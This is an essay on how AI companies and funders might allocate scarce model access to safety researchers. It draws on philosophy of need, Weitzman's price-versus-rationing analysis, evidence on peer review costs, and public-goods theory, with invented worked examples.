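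Scanlon suggests a way to use the information without agreeing with James. He argues that a desire hardly ever gives a person a reason to act, and that the reason usually lies in whatever makes the thing desirable. If someone would want to learn French once they fully understood what speaking it would be like, their reason to learn is the benefits of speaking French, and the desire is a sign of those benefits. An allocator can likewise treat a strong desire as evidence of a good reason, and then ask what the reason is. This works less well for a researcher with a promising hunch that she can't yet explain.

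### A researcher's need is derivative

The tests below extend these philosophers' distinction to safety research. They are a proposal, not an established standard, and none of the philosophers was writing about access to AI models.

Researchers need tokens in order to do something, not in the way that hungry people need food. Barry's formula therefore fits them well, and the moral importance of their need depends entirely on its purpose. A researcher who is refused may lose a paper or even a career. Those losses are real, but they don't justify putting safety research before other research, because a historian can lose a career too. Safety research's special claim comes from the people it would protect, such as a model's users.

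The strength of a derivative claim depends on how likely access is to protect those people. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain flaw, a 50% chance that a team with access would find it, and a 50% chance that the company would then fix it in time. Access then has a 5% chance of preventing the harm. If the flaw would otherwise help criminals defraud 10,000 people, access would protect 500 of them on average. A less dramatic project that is more likely to lead to a fix could easily have a stronger claim.

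A researcher's poverty matters to the claim for free tokens only because a poor team that is refused them may have to stop, while a rich team can buy them and still protect users. That is a good argument for OpenAI's interest in applicants of limited means.

The paternalism objection also changes. An allocator who turns down a researcher isn't telling her what is good for her, because the need belongs to other people. But those people rarely take part in the decision, and most don't know the research exists.

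### Four tests

An allocator could put four questions to each request:

1. What harm would follow if the request were refused?
2. When would access come too late?
3. Would an older or open-weight model do?
4. What is the smallest quantity that would be enough?

The harm test covers who would suffer, how badly, and how much difference this particular team would make. If three other teams are already running the same evaluation, refusing a fourth may do little harm. Dworkin's insurance question is a rough check: would most people pay something in advance to have this work done if they didn't know whether they would be among the victims?

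The harm test puts basic research at a disadvantage. An interpretability team looking for the mechanism behind deception can't name the people its work would protect or say when it would protect them. The work may eventually protect more people than any single evaluation, but an allocator who considered only urgency would keep postponing it. This is a reason to reserve some capacity for less urgent research.

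The deadline test matters only for requests that pass the harm test. A conference deadline, like the one in Anthropic's example of an urgent case, counts for little because missing it mostly harms the researcher. Among requests that pass, deadlines help decide who goes first. An allocator who can serve one team today and another next week may not have to choose between them.

The substitute test applies Wiggins's idea of substitutability to models. Researchers who use a model to do work for them will often fail the test, because another model could do the same work. Someone testing whether a particular model deceives its users will pass, because another model's honesty is no evidence about the one being tested.

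The quantity test separates the part of a request that meets a need from the part that satisfies a desire. A need can be fully met, but a research group can almost always think of another experiment it would like to run. If ten repetitions would answer the question and the team asks for thirty, only the first ten are urgently needed.

How an allocator could check the answers is a separate problem, since every applicant has a reason to exaggerate.

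### Four requests for the same tokens

Suppose an AI company has set aside enough chips this week to serve $20,000 worth of tokens at list price, on any of its models. It has already given four applicants permission to use the models they want, so only capacity is scarce. The applicants and their numbers are invented.

An outside evaluator has ten days before a company releases a new model and wants to test whether it will help users break into computer systems. She asks for $15,000 worth of tokens to run her tests fifteen times, though ten runs would be enough.

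A doctoral student wants $1,000 worth of access to frontier models to replicate a published finding about how language models respond to pressure. The original study used several models, and an open-weight model would serve him just as well.

A wealthy laboratory wants all $20,000 worth so that its researchers can try more ideas each day. It would happily use more.

A fourth team is following an active incident in which attackers are using one of the company's models to steal patient records from hospitals. It asks for $20,000 worth of model access: $8,000 to sort logs, which an open model could do, and $12,000 to reproduce the attack on the model the attackers are using.

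| Request | Harm if refused | Deadline | Would another model do? | Smallest sufficient quantity | Bid per $1 of tokens at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A dangerous ability may reach the public | Ten days | No | $10,000 | $0.80 |
| Doctoral student | A replication is delayed | None | Yes | Nothing from this pool | $0.50 |
| Wealthy laboratory | Its projects take longer | None | For some of the work | No clear limit | $3.00 |
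| Incident team | More patients lose their records | Now | Only for the logs | $12,000 | $1.00 |

If the company ranks the applicants by bid, the order is the laboratory, the incident team, the evaluator and the student, and the laboratory takes everything for $60,000. If it ranks them by urgency, the incident team and the evaluator come ahead of the laboratory, although they offer at most a third of its price.

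The laboratory may be bidding because it has a very good idea. If it told the company that it was close to a method for detecting the hospital attacks, its request would pass the harm test and get higher priority. But "We want to go faster" describes a desire, even if the laboratory pays three times the list price.

The student has no urgent claim to this pool, even though he is the poorest applicant. With the $500 he would have paid, he could rent an H100 for about 180 hours at October's transaction price and run the open model himself. He would have an urgent claim if the finding concerned only this company's model, because no other model could confirm it.

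The two urgent requests total $22,000, which is $2,000 more than the company has. If the pool refills every week, the company can fund both in time. The incident team gets its $12,000 now, and the evaluator gets $8,000 now and $2,000 next week, three days before the release.

If the pool doesn't refill in time, the company has to choose a rule. Proportional shares would give the incident team about $10,900 and the evaluator about $9,100. But if the incident team needs at least $12,000 to reproduce the attack, it would be better to meet that need in full and let the evaluator run her tests eight times instead of ten, which would increase the random error in her average result by about 12%. Miller is puzzled by evidence that people attach special value to meeting a need completely, but in research this often makes sense because half an experiment may be useless.

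Now suppose that neither team can use less than its minimum, that the incident team would almost certainly protect 1,000 patients, and that the evaluator has a 1% chance of preventing harm to 100,000 people. Each would protect 1,000 people on average. Neither can wait, because the incident is happening now and the evaluator's opportunity will be gone before the pool refills, so the two teams are tied on the tests.

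People disagree about similar choices in medicine. Miller cites a survey on organ transplants in which the public split fairly evenly on whether the most urgent patients should get scarce organs even when their prospects are uncertain. Medical professionals gave more weight to long-term survival. The company could use its judgement or draw lots, but it couldn't claim that either team's need was clearly greater.

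In a week with no incident or release, the tests would rank the laboratory and the student equally, since neither has an urgent claim. The student can go elsewhere, and the company can sell all $20,000 worth to the laboratory without leaving an urgent need unmet.

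## When does need-based allocation do better than price?

Need-based allocation does better than price when bids are a poor guide to need and an allocator can judge need fairly accurately with little effort. For example, a team tracing an attack on hospital records has a more urgent claim to tokens than a rich laboratory that bids three times as much. But a seller only has to compare bids, whereas an allocator has to assess each team's need, which takes time and can go wrong.

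### Why a bid can mislead

Teams' budgets differ for reasons that have little to do with the value of their work. A team's bid depends on which country it works in, whether it sells anything, and whether its last grant application succeeded. Two teams with equally promising plans may therefore bid very different amounts for the same tokens.

Independent critics are often among the poorest bidders. A marketing firm earns back what it spends on a model, but a researcher looking for the model's faults has nothing to sell, and may turn down the developer's money to stay independent. Some critics are better funded, such as METR, which could outbid most university groups for any model on public sale. Lack of money is a bigger problem for new groups and for work on questions that no large donor funds.

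Money can also arrive too late. An evaluator with ten days before a model's release can't wait for a funding round, even if a donor would have paid for her tests. Advance grants help only the teams that donors had already thought of. If the company agrees that she needs access, it can give it to her for free the same day.

Many public computing centres use queues instead of prices, and a queue that ignores deadlines can waste valuable work. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a report on British research computing, simulated 500 jobs, each with a deadline and a scientific value. First come, first served finished 341 jobs on time, and the queues tested preserved only about two-thirds of the total value. A schedule made with full knowledge of every job finished all 500 on time, although the average wait was almost twice as long.

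Moving jobs with deadlines up the queue barely helped, with 340 finished on time, and neither did moving up high-value jobs, with 339. Knowing which jobs are urgent may not be enough if the allocator doesn't know what is coming next. The values were invented and the simulation covered a single set of jobs, so the size of the loss is only a rough estimate.

### Weitzman's comparison

The economist Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...?*, compared a market price with the crudest form of rationing, an equal share for everyone. He had goods such as food and medical care in mind, but the model also works for chip-hours. Each team's demand is

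x = A − Bkp + e

where x is the number of hours the team buys at price p. A is what an average team would use if the hours were free, and B is how sharply demand falls as the price rises. The need shift, e, is how many more or fewer hours a team wants than other teams with the same means, and it averages zero. The weight of money, k, averages 1. It is higher for a poor team, because each dollar it spends on chips costs it more in other things. (Weitzman wrote ε for e and λ for k.)

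The comparison takes five steps:

1. Average demand is A − Bp. In a market, the price settles where this equals the average supply per team.
2. If every team had the same budget, k would be 1 for all of them, and each would buy the average supply plus its own e. Weitzman treats this as the ideal allocation.
3. With unequal budgets, a team buys A − Bkp + e, which differs from the ideal by Bp(1 − k). Poor teams get too little and rich teams too much, whatever their needs.
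4. An equal ration gives every team the average supply, which differs from the ideal by e.
5. Weitzman squares these errors, so that large ones count for more, and averages them. The loss from pricing is B²p²Var(k) and the loss from an equal ration is Var(e), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread.

Suppose A is 200, B is 10 and the price is $10 an hour, so the average team gets 100 hours. Half the teams have a need shift of +40 and the other half have a shift of −40. Half of each group is rich (k = 0.5) and half is poor (k = 1.5).

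| Team | Ideal hours | Hours bought at $10 | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 140 | 190 | 100 |
| Rich, low need | 60 | 110 | 100 |
| Poor, high need | 140 | 90 | 100 |
| Poor, low need | 60 | 10 | 100 |

The ration does better than pricing here. Pricing misses the ideal by 50 hours for every team, a squared loss of 2,500, while the ration misses by 40 hours, a squared loss of 1,600. Under pricing, a rich team with little need buys more hours than a poor team with great need. Safety research would look like this if a few groups had company-sized budgets and the rest relied on student grants.

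If budgets are less unequal, with k at 0.7 or 1.3, the four teams buy 170, 90, 110 and 30 hours, in the order of the table. Pricing is off by 30 hours for each team, a loss of 900, which is smaller than the ration's loss. Each high-need team now gets more than either low-need team. This case is closer to a group of universities with similar grants, where most of the difference in bids comes from what the teams want to do.

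If budgets were equal, pricing would cause no loss, but rationing would still cause a loss of 1,600. This is the formal argument for giving poorly funded researchers money rather than chips, as long as the money arrives in time.

A shortage strengthens the case for rationing. If the average supply fell from 100 hours to 80, the price would rise to $12. In the less unequal case, the loss from pricing would rise from 900 to 1,296, while the loss from rationing would stay the same. Budgets matter more when chips are expensive, as they were in the spring of 2026.

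Nobody can observe k directly, but Weitzman also stated his result in terms of purchases. Pricing does better if the variance of demand among teams with the same budget is more than half the variance among all teams. This ratio is 39% in the very unequal case and 64% in the milder one. A company with usage records and some idea of its customers' budgets could estimate the ratio.

The test relies on Weitzman's assumption that teams' needs and budgets are unrelated. If poorer teams tend to have greater needs, the effects of need and budget on what teams buy partly cancel out. Demand then seems to depend less on budgets than it does, and the test favours pricing too often.

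### What the formula leaves out

Weitzman described a higher e as "a more intense desire" and measured it by how much a team buys compared with equally rich teams. His ideal therefore corrects for wealth but not for urgency. A lab that is unusually eager to work faster has a high e, even if a delay would harm nobody.

This comparison also leaves out the benefit to outsiders. Suppose that benefit would justify giving half the teams 30 more hours each and the others 30 fewer, regardless of what the teams want for themselves. With equal budgets, pricing would then produce a loss of 900 rather than zero, because teams don't bid for benefits they don't care about. An equal ration would do no better, since it doesn't account for that benefit either.

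Weitzman also assumed that supply was fixed, which favours rationing because it ignores the fact that higher prices bring more chips to market over time. He set aside what happens to the money, which he said "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". In the example, a seller collects an average of $1,000 from each team. If a public cluster charged the same price and returned the revenue to the teams in equal grants, the poor teams would be much better off than if an AI company kept the money.

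### Adding a committee

An equal ration ignores differences in need. A committee would try to estimate each team's need, and extending Weitzman's example gives an idea of how accurate it has to be. Suppose the errors in its estimates average zero and have a standard deviation of 30 hours. If it allocates chips by those estimates, its loss is 30 squared, or 900, before counting the resources spent on applications.

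| Method | k at 0.5 or 1.5 | k at 0.7 or 1.3 | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2,500 | 900 | 0 |
| Equal ration | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Committee | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The committee does best when budgets are very unequal and ties with pricing when they are less unequal. It would do worse than an equal ration if the standard deviation of its errors rose above 40 hours.

Weitzman's demand curve lets us convert these losses from squared hours to dollars. A team that misses its ideal by d hours loses an average of d²/(2B) dollars, measured by what a dollar is worth to a team of average means. In the very unequal case, the loss per team is $125 with pricing, $80 with an equal ration and $45 with the committee.

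The committee therefore saves $35 per team compared with the ration. If researchers' time is worth $50 an hour, an application that takes more than 42 minutes outweighs that saving. Compared with pricing, the committee saves $80, or about an hour and a half of work. If every quantity were a hundred times larger, so that the average team used $100,000 worth of chips, the committee would do better than the ration as long as an application took less than 70 hours. Judging need makes sense for large requests, but an equal share may be better for small ones.

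### Redistribution through markets

Weitzman considered only two simple rules. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) looks for the best possible rule in a market where money matters more to some people than to others. The market's organiser wants to maximise total utility, but can't see how much any one person values the good or a dollar.

They found that the ordinary market price is not always best. When sellers are much poorer than buyers, the organiser should charge buyers more than it pays sellers and share the difference among the sellers. When people on the same side of the market are very unequal, and their market behaviour reveals who is poor, it may be best to control the price and ration the good, even though some of it then goes to the wrong people.

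The case for rationing is weaker for buyers, such as researchers who need tokens. In a working paper of the same title, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) found that, under certain technical conditions, rationing is never optimal for buyers unless the organiser has no way to pay people a lump sum. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, uses taxi apps to explain why. Cheaper rides mostly help the wealthy people who ride often, because the poorest ride least. Similarly, a general discount on tokens would mostly help heavy users and do little for a student who couldn't afford many tokens even at the lower price.

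Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* (2024) has a simpler model with only buyers. Each person has a welfare weight, the social value of giving them a dollar, and the average weight is 1. Dworczak assumes that willingness to pay is spread evenly and that the organiser returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. A price is then best if no group of people with the same willingness to pay has an average weight above 2. If some group does, rationing may be optimal, depending on the cost of supply. Under rationing, buyers would choose between a high price with guaranteed delivery and a lower price with only a chance of getting the good.

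Even when charging a price is best, the best price may be above cost. Suppose bids range from nothing to $1, supply costs 30 cents, and the weight falls steadily from 1.5 for the lowest bidders to 0.5 for the highest. Dworczak's formula then gives a price of about 42 cents, and the revenue above cost is enough to pay everyone about 7 cents. An organiser who cares about the poor would do better here by sending them money than by cutting the price.

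Need-based allocation helps only if low bids are a sign of low budgets. If most low bidders have weaker ideas instead, the cheap tokens go to weak projects. The low bidders for frontier models probably include both teams with small budgets and teams with weaker ideas, but no one has measured how many there are of each.

*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) restates a classic theorem that income taxes are enough for redistribution, without interfering in particular markets, if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences meet a certain condition. The equivalent for research would be a donor who could see every team's budget and make them all equal. Few donors can do that, and donors also can't control what AI companies charge. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) examines public programmes in general when the planner can't control private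 prices. The best programme in that case usually combines a public option, subsidies that vary with the amount used, and ordinary purchases.

### What applications cost

Most of the evidence on the cost of judging applications comes from research grants. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, studied four schemes at two British funders, one for medicine and one for engineering and physical sciences. Between April 2022 and June 2023, they asked 12,617 applicants, reviewers and panel members how much time they had spent, and valued that time at average academic salaries.

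Each application cost £24,445, or about 3% of the amount requested. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so all the applications together cost 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of that cost. Lead researchers spent a median of 25 days on a proposal. Only 11% of the people surveyed replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply, but a 2006 study of the British research councils also found 13%. An Australian study put the applicants' time alone at 14%, and estimates for a New Zealand fund go up to 35%.

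Other studies of applicants' time give similar figures. *Can't We Do Better?* cites an average of 38 days for a new proposal to Australia's medical research council and 28 days for a resubmission. It also cites a survey of psychologists and astronomers in which a proposal took 15 days of the lead investigator's time and 7 days of other investigators' time. The time spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won funding. The survey, reported in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, counted everything from background reading to letters of support.

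Some of the time spent applying is useful anyway. In Pollitt and colleagues' survey, 85% of applicants said applying helped them develop new collaborations, and 80% said it sharpened their thinking. A safety team has to design its evaluation whether or not somebody else pays for the tokens, so need-based allocation adds only the work of persuading the allocator.

In the chip example, the committee's advantage over an equal ration was worth 3.5% of what the average team used, and its advantage over pricing 8%. If the effort of applying were worth 3%, it would cancel most of the advantage over an equal ration. At 13%, the figure when three-quarters of applicants get nothing, it would outweigh both advantages. Grants differ from chip-hours in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a committee should turn away as few serious applicants as possible, or screen out unpromising ones before they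 have written much.

Reviewers' time is also scarce. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed staff at seven British organisations that run or oversee research computing. Operators described reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours, and some centres took months to reach a decision. Zachariadis and colleagues concluded that these reviews, rather than the hardware, were the main limit on expanding the system.

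Language models could make this worse, because they make applications easier to write but may not make them much easier to judge. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models this problem for research submissions and finds that when reviewers' time is free, making submissions easier to produce can reduce the amount of verified knowledge. In the model, charging researchers for the reviewing time they use removes the problem, although payment by the hour wouldn't make reviewers careful. In need-based allocation, however, a fee would deter the poorest applicants first, which is the fault in pricing that the committee was supposed to correct.

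### How well do reviewers judge?

The committee in the example made fairly small errors, but real reviewers often disagree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The averages were between 0.18 and 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and between 0.38 and 0.55 for six research areas in a study of 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund.

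The example's committee would need a correlation of 0.64, which is above all of these. At 0.37, a committee that took its scores at face value would have a loss of about 2,700, which is worse than an equal ration and even worse than pricing with very unequal budgets. Its loss would fall to about 1,000 if it trusted its scores less, starting each team at an equal share and moving only 37% of the way towards its estimate of what the team needed.

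This calculation treats disagreement as error, which is only roughly right. Reviewers can agree and all be wrong, and some disagreement is useful because reviewers know different things. The studies also measured opinions about research proposals in general, not about urgency. Still, a literature review quoted in *Registered report protocol* concludes that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

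However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who assessed each proposal to a large European scheme. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. Reviewing can therefore work better than you would expect from the American and Austrian figures, at least when the criteria are clear and the experts discuss each case.

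Choosing better reviewers may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise or similarity to one another. They found several associations, most of them small.

Reviewers agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82% of the time on whether a poorer application was good enough to fund, but only 33 to 35% of the time for applications with the best scores. An allocator could therefore trust a committee to reject requests with no plausible link to safety, but be much more sceptical of its ranking of the rest. The allocator could choose among those by lottery.

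### Exaggeration and favouritism

Applicants can overstate their needs more easily under need-based allocation than in a market, where they would have to pay for what they say they want. If applicants can move up the queue just by ticking a box marked "urgent", most will tick it. Honest applicants then lose out, and the allocator soon can't use the box to tell which requests are urgent. Zachariadis and colleagues propose testing a scheduler that accounts for how quickly a job loses its value, but only as a pilot, because "self-declared urgency invites exaggeration".

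Supercomputer users ask for more time than they need because the scheduling software commonly kills jobs that overrun their bookings. Adding a margin is partly sensible, but it makes the queue harder to plan. An honest safety researcher who isn't sure how many tokens an evaluation will use has the same reason to ask for too many.

Suppose a team could get $5,000 worth of extra tokens by exaggerating its need, with a one-in-ten chance that the allocator will find out afterwards. Exaggerating would leave the team worse off on average only if the penalty were equivalent to losing more than $50,000. A ban from future access might be that large a loss for an established group, but it wouldn't deter someone who planned to apply only once.

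Favouritism is harder to detect. A seller who takes the highest bid has no reason to care who the bidder is, while a committee may prefer people it knows, fashionable topics or famous universities. Some applicants in Pollitt and colleagues' survey complained of biased reviewers, and one described a system stacked in favour of "a small cadre". These complaints are weak evidence of bias, since they came mostly from people who had failed to get funding. But women and non-white applicants in the same survey spent more days on their applications, after allowing for other differences, so the process can burden some applicants more than others even when the decision is fair.

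An AI company has a conflict of interest when it judges need, because the applicant may want to show that its model is unsafe. Even if it didn't mean to silence her, the company could reject her because its staff think her concern is exaggerated. Anthropic doesn't give reasons when it rejects applications for credits, so outsiders can't tell whether critics fare worse than other applicants. A committee outside the company would have less reason to protect it, but could still have its own favourites.

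### Short forms, audits and default awards

Shorter forms are the most obvious way to reduce the work of applying. Applicants told Pollitt and colleagues that funders should first ask only for the scientific case, then request budgets and data plans from those who pass. An allocator of tokens could ask for even less at first, such as a sentence or two on each of the four tests of harm, deadline, substitute and quantity.

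The Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation tried short proposals in four funding rounds in 2012 and 2013. According to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants spent about seven days on average preparing a proposal and heard the result in six to eight weeks. But only 21 of the 228 eligible applications were funded, so applicants spent about 76 days of work for every award, and the average award was only around A$57,000. Shortening the form doesn't save much time per award when nearly all applications fail. Six weeks is also far too long to wait for an evaluator who has only ten days.

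Auditing how projects use their allocations can replace some of the checking before allocation. DiRAC, a British computing service, reviews projects that use less than 50% of a small allocation or less than 80% of a large one. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend comparing what users requested with what they used and considering that record in future allocations, with mild penalties, a right of appeal and a grace period for newcomers. AI companies could do this with little extra work because they already count every token.

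Usage figures don't show whether a team needed the tokens it used. A team that expects a penalty for using too little may run pointless experiments to reach the threshold. DiRAC's credits also expire each quarter, which gives users another reason to use them up. It would be better to let teams return unused tokens without penalty, and to have an auditor read a sample of the work done with the rest. If the auditor is the company whose model the team is studying, someone independent should read the sample instead.

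Small default awards avoid most of the judging that need-based allocation requires. Suppose 1,000 eligible safety researchers each want tokens from a $1 million pool. If each spends a day applying, and a day's work is worth $400, the applications cost $400,000. The chosen projects would have to be worth 40% more per dollar than the average project to make up for that cost. Giving each researcher $1,000 worth of tokens after a quick eligibility check costs almost nothing to administer, and nobody has to persuade a company that her criticism deserves support.

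If small grants were given without full review, much of the money would go to projects of little value, and more people would claim to be safety researchers. Such grants also couldn't pay for an agent evaluation that needs $10,000 worth of tokens. Full review makes more sense for requests of that size because more is at stake in each decision. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a similar division for British supercomputers, with a light, rapid route for small or exploratory requests and ordinary review for the rest.

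In an emergency, even a short review may take too long. An allocator could vet teams once a year and keep a list of approved ones. Each team on the list could draw a fixed amount immediately when it declares an emergency, and the allocator would examine the claim afterwards. A team that raised a false alarm would lose its place. The list would have to stay open to newcomers, or it would favour the established groups that already find it easiest to raise money.

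## When is access for safety research a public good?

Comparing bids or needs helps to allocate access, but it doesn't explain why anyone should give researchers tokens or chips for free. Supporters of free access often argue that safety research is a public good. Economists define that term more narrowly than most people do, and under their definition access is usually not a public good, although what researchers learn from it can be.

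### Four kinds of good

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if its owner can practically keep people from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use these two properties to sort international goods into four kinds:

- Private goods, such as an oil reserve, are rival and excludable.
- Club goods, such as a satellite network, are excludable but not rival.
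- Common goods, such as fish in the ocean, are rival but not excludable.
- Public goods, such as a stable climate, are neither rival nor excludable.

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson defined a collective consumption good as one that each person can consume with "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Richard Musgrave created the modern two-part definition in 1969 by adding a second test, whether people can be excluded from using the good.

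Critics objected that most of what governments provide doesn't fit Samuelson's definition. Roads and hospitals, for example, get worse as more people use them. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson agreed and replied that he had described an extreme case and that most real goods fall somewhere between the extremes.

James Buchanan's theory of clubs (1965) deals with goods that fall between private and public. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains it with the example of a swimming pool. Extra members reduce each person's share of the cost, but too many crowd the water, so a pool of a given size has a best number of members.

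Suppose safety groups share a cluster that costs $90,000 a year, and each group loses $100 worth of time in the queue for every group that belongs. With 15 groups, each pays $6,000 and loses $1,500 to queueing, for a total of $7,500. The total is the same with 60 groups, because each pays $1,500 and loses $6,000 to queueing. It is lowest with 30 groups, at $6,000 each. If more groups want to join, the members should consider buying more chips before they turn anyone away.

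### Where access fits

The table applies these definitions to what safety researchers use and produce.

| Item | Rival? | Excludable? | Closest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Spare capacity on a hosted model | Not until it fills up | Yes | Club |
| A free cluster, among its approved users | Yes | No | Common |
| Downloadable weights | No | Hardly, once released | Public, or nearly so |
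| A published safety finding | No | No | Public |
| An unpublished safety finding | No | Yes | Club |

In *On Membership in Clubs*, Fraser and Hollander give the telephone system as an example of a club good because callers share it, the operator can cut them off, and too many calls at once will clog it. A hosted model with idle chips is similar. One more researcher can use it without taking anything from other customers until the servers are busy, at which point the tokens become private goods.

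Millions of people can hold copies of the same downloadable weights, but running the model still takes chips. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that people can share a downloadable model worldwide and that nobody can retract it.

An unpublished finding could help other developers without being used up, but its owner can withhold it. A paywall also keeps people from reading a paper, and Blomquist and colleagues count academic journals as club goods. A finding is fully public only if anyone can read it for free.

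Access is normally an input to a public good rather than a public good itself. Blomquist and colleagues describe compute, funding and talent as rival and excludable, but the knowledge that safety research produces as often public. Similarly, steel remains a private good when a navy buys it to defend a country. Bucknall and Trager found that a lack of access frequently limits research, so access matters a great deal, but it is still rival.

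The distinction affects what a fair or efficient price would be. Serving one more user of a pure public good costs nothing, as Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains, so there is no reason to charge people to read a safety finding. But one more user of a busy chip displaces someone else, so even if a donor has good reason to pay for the chips, someone has to decide which researchers get them.

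### The $30,000 evaluation

Suppose an evaluation of a widely used model would cost $30,000. Ten parties, such as hospitals, insurers and rival developers, would each gain $8,000 from reading the results. A party that paid the full cost itself would lose $22,000, so none of them buys the evaluation. Yet together they would gain $80,000, which is $50,000 more than the cost.

Samuelson showed how to work out the right amount of a good like this. If ten people each want a sandwich, someone has to make ten sandwiches, so for private goods we add up the quantities that people want. All ten parties can read the same evaluation, so here we add up what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition is that supply should grow until

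MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB₁₀ = MC

where MB is the marginal benefit, or what one more unit is worth to each party, and MC is the marginal cost of producing it.

Suppose the evaluators could add further rounds of testing at $30,000 each. A second round would be worth another $4,000 to each party, or $40,000 in total, so it should be funded. A third would add only $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total, so funding should stop after two rounds, even though everybody would learn something from a third.

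The parties could split the cost of the first round, which would leave each of them $5,000 better off. But four of them could cover it at $7,500 each, and the other six would then each gain $8,000 without paying, so everyone would rather be one of the six. This is free riding, which Musgrave described in a footnote in 1939. In a large group, one person's missing contribution makes almost no difference, so each person can hold back without reprisals, and if they all do, the good goes unfunded.

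Ten known parties might solve this with a contract that takes effect only if they all sign. That becomes harder when they gain different amounts. Suppose five would gain $15,000 each and the other five $1,000 each, still $80,000 in total. Splitting the cost equally, at $3,000 each, would make the second five worse off. Splitting it in proportion to the gains, at $5,625 and $375, would leave everyone better off, but would also give a party that gains $15,000 a reason to claim that it gains only $1,000.

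Samuelson concluded that neither markets nor voluntary contributions could overcome this, because people hide what a public good is worth to them. Hammond observes that Samuelson did not say what would work instead. A funder therefore has to estimate the benefits as an outsider, which is as uncertain as judging need.

A project can go ahead despite free riding. If one of the ten parties stood to gain $35,000, it would buy the evaluation for itself, and the others could read the results for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged." An AI company may well be that member when the model being evaluated is its own.

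### When is a subsidy justified?

Four conditions follow from this example. They extend the theory to research access, which Samuelson and Buchanan never considered.

1. The researchers publish their results. If only two of the ten parties could read the evaluation, the total gain would be $16,000, well below the cost.
2. The results apply beyond one company's product. Otherwise that company is likely to get much of the gain, and it can pay.
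3. The work would not happen anyway. If there were a 70% chance that somebody else would fund the same evaluation, a subsidy would add only $24,000 of benefit on average.
4. The work does not mainly speed up AI capabilities. If faster development cost each party $6,000 in extra risk, the net gain would fall to $20,000.

The condition on capabilities is the hardest to check. Blomquist and colleagues list some safety work that is clearly separable from capabilities, such as testing protocols, incident response plans, and tools that detect harmful content. They say other work, including technical alignment research and reliability improvements, is closely tied to capabilities. Even they have difficulty classifying interpretability. They warn that it could enable riskier applications, but later give interpretability tools as an example of work that can be credibly separated from capabilities.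 A funder would have to judge each project on its details.

The table applies the conditions to three projects.

| Condition | Embedded evaluation with redactions | Replication on open weights | Red-team exercise on one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published? | In part | Yes | Usually not |
| Useful beyond one product? | In part | Often | Rarely |
| Unlikely to happen anyway? | Depends on the company | Often | No, if the company needs it before launch |
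| Not mainly about capabilities? | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Case for a subsidy | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

An embedded evaluation is a public good only to the extent that outsiders can read the results, and even the best terms evaluators have won let a company redact parts of the report. In the $30,000 example, the evaluation would still be worth funding if redactions cut each party's gain from $8,000 to $4,000, but not if they cut it below $3,000. A funder should therefore agree with the company before the work starts on what it may redact. The case for funding is stronger if evaluators can reuse the methods at other companies, and weaker if the findings help the company train a better product.

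A replication on open weights meets the conditions most easily. Anyone can read the result and repeat the work, and the company that released the model may see little reason to pay for either. The main doubt is whether the result also holds for closed frontier models. The doctoral student who had no urgent claim to a company's tokens could still have a good claim to a research subsidy, since public goods don't have to be urgent. He needs money for chips but no special permission, because the weights are open.

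In a red-team exercise, people attack a model to find its weaknesses. If the company keeps the results and uses them to fix its own product, it should pay for the exercise. Some of the benefit goes to people outside the company, such as potential fraud victims, so the company may still do too little testing. But making it pay for the harm, or requiring it to test, addresses this more directly than a subsidy, which would use public money to cover one of the company's ordinary costs. The case for a subsidy is stronger if the team discovers an attack that works on many companies' models and publishes it after those companies have had time to respond.

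### AI safety as a global public good

Some people make a much broader claim about what counts as a public good. In September 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Gardels wrote about in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Noema magazine). According to Blomquist and colleagues, the scientists' statement treats safety protocols and ways of verifying them as public goods. The Manhattan Declaration, issued the same month, emphasises scientific understanding of AI, and a report by a United Nations advisory body adds institutions and infrastructure.

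The economic argument is the same as in the $30,000 example, but on a larger scale. A country that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, but people everywhere benefit if the research prevents a disaster that would cross borders. Each country is therefore tempted to wait for others to pay.

Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways in which countries can supply global public goods, and each would favour a different use of researchers' access:

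- In an aggregate effort, everyone's contributions add up. Many small evaluations that feed into a shared testing standard would fit this pattern.
- In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful place. Funders would then support testing where there is least of it.
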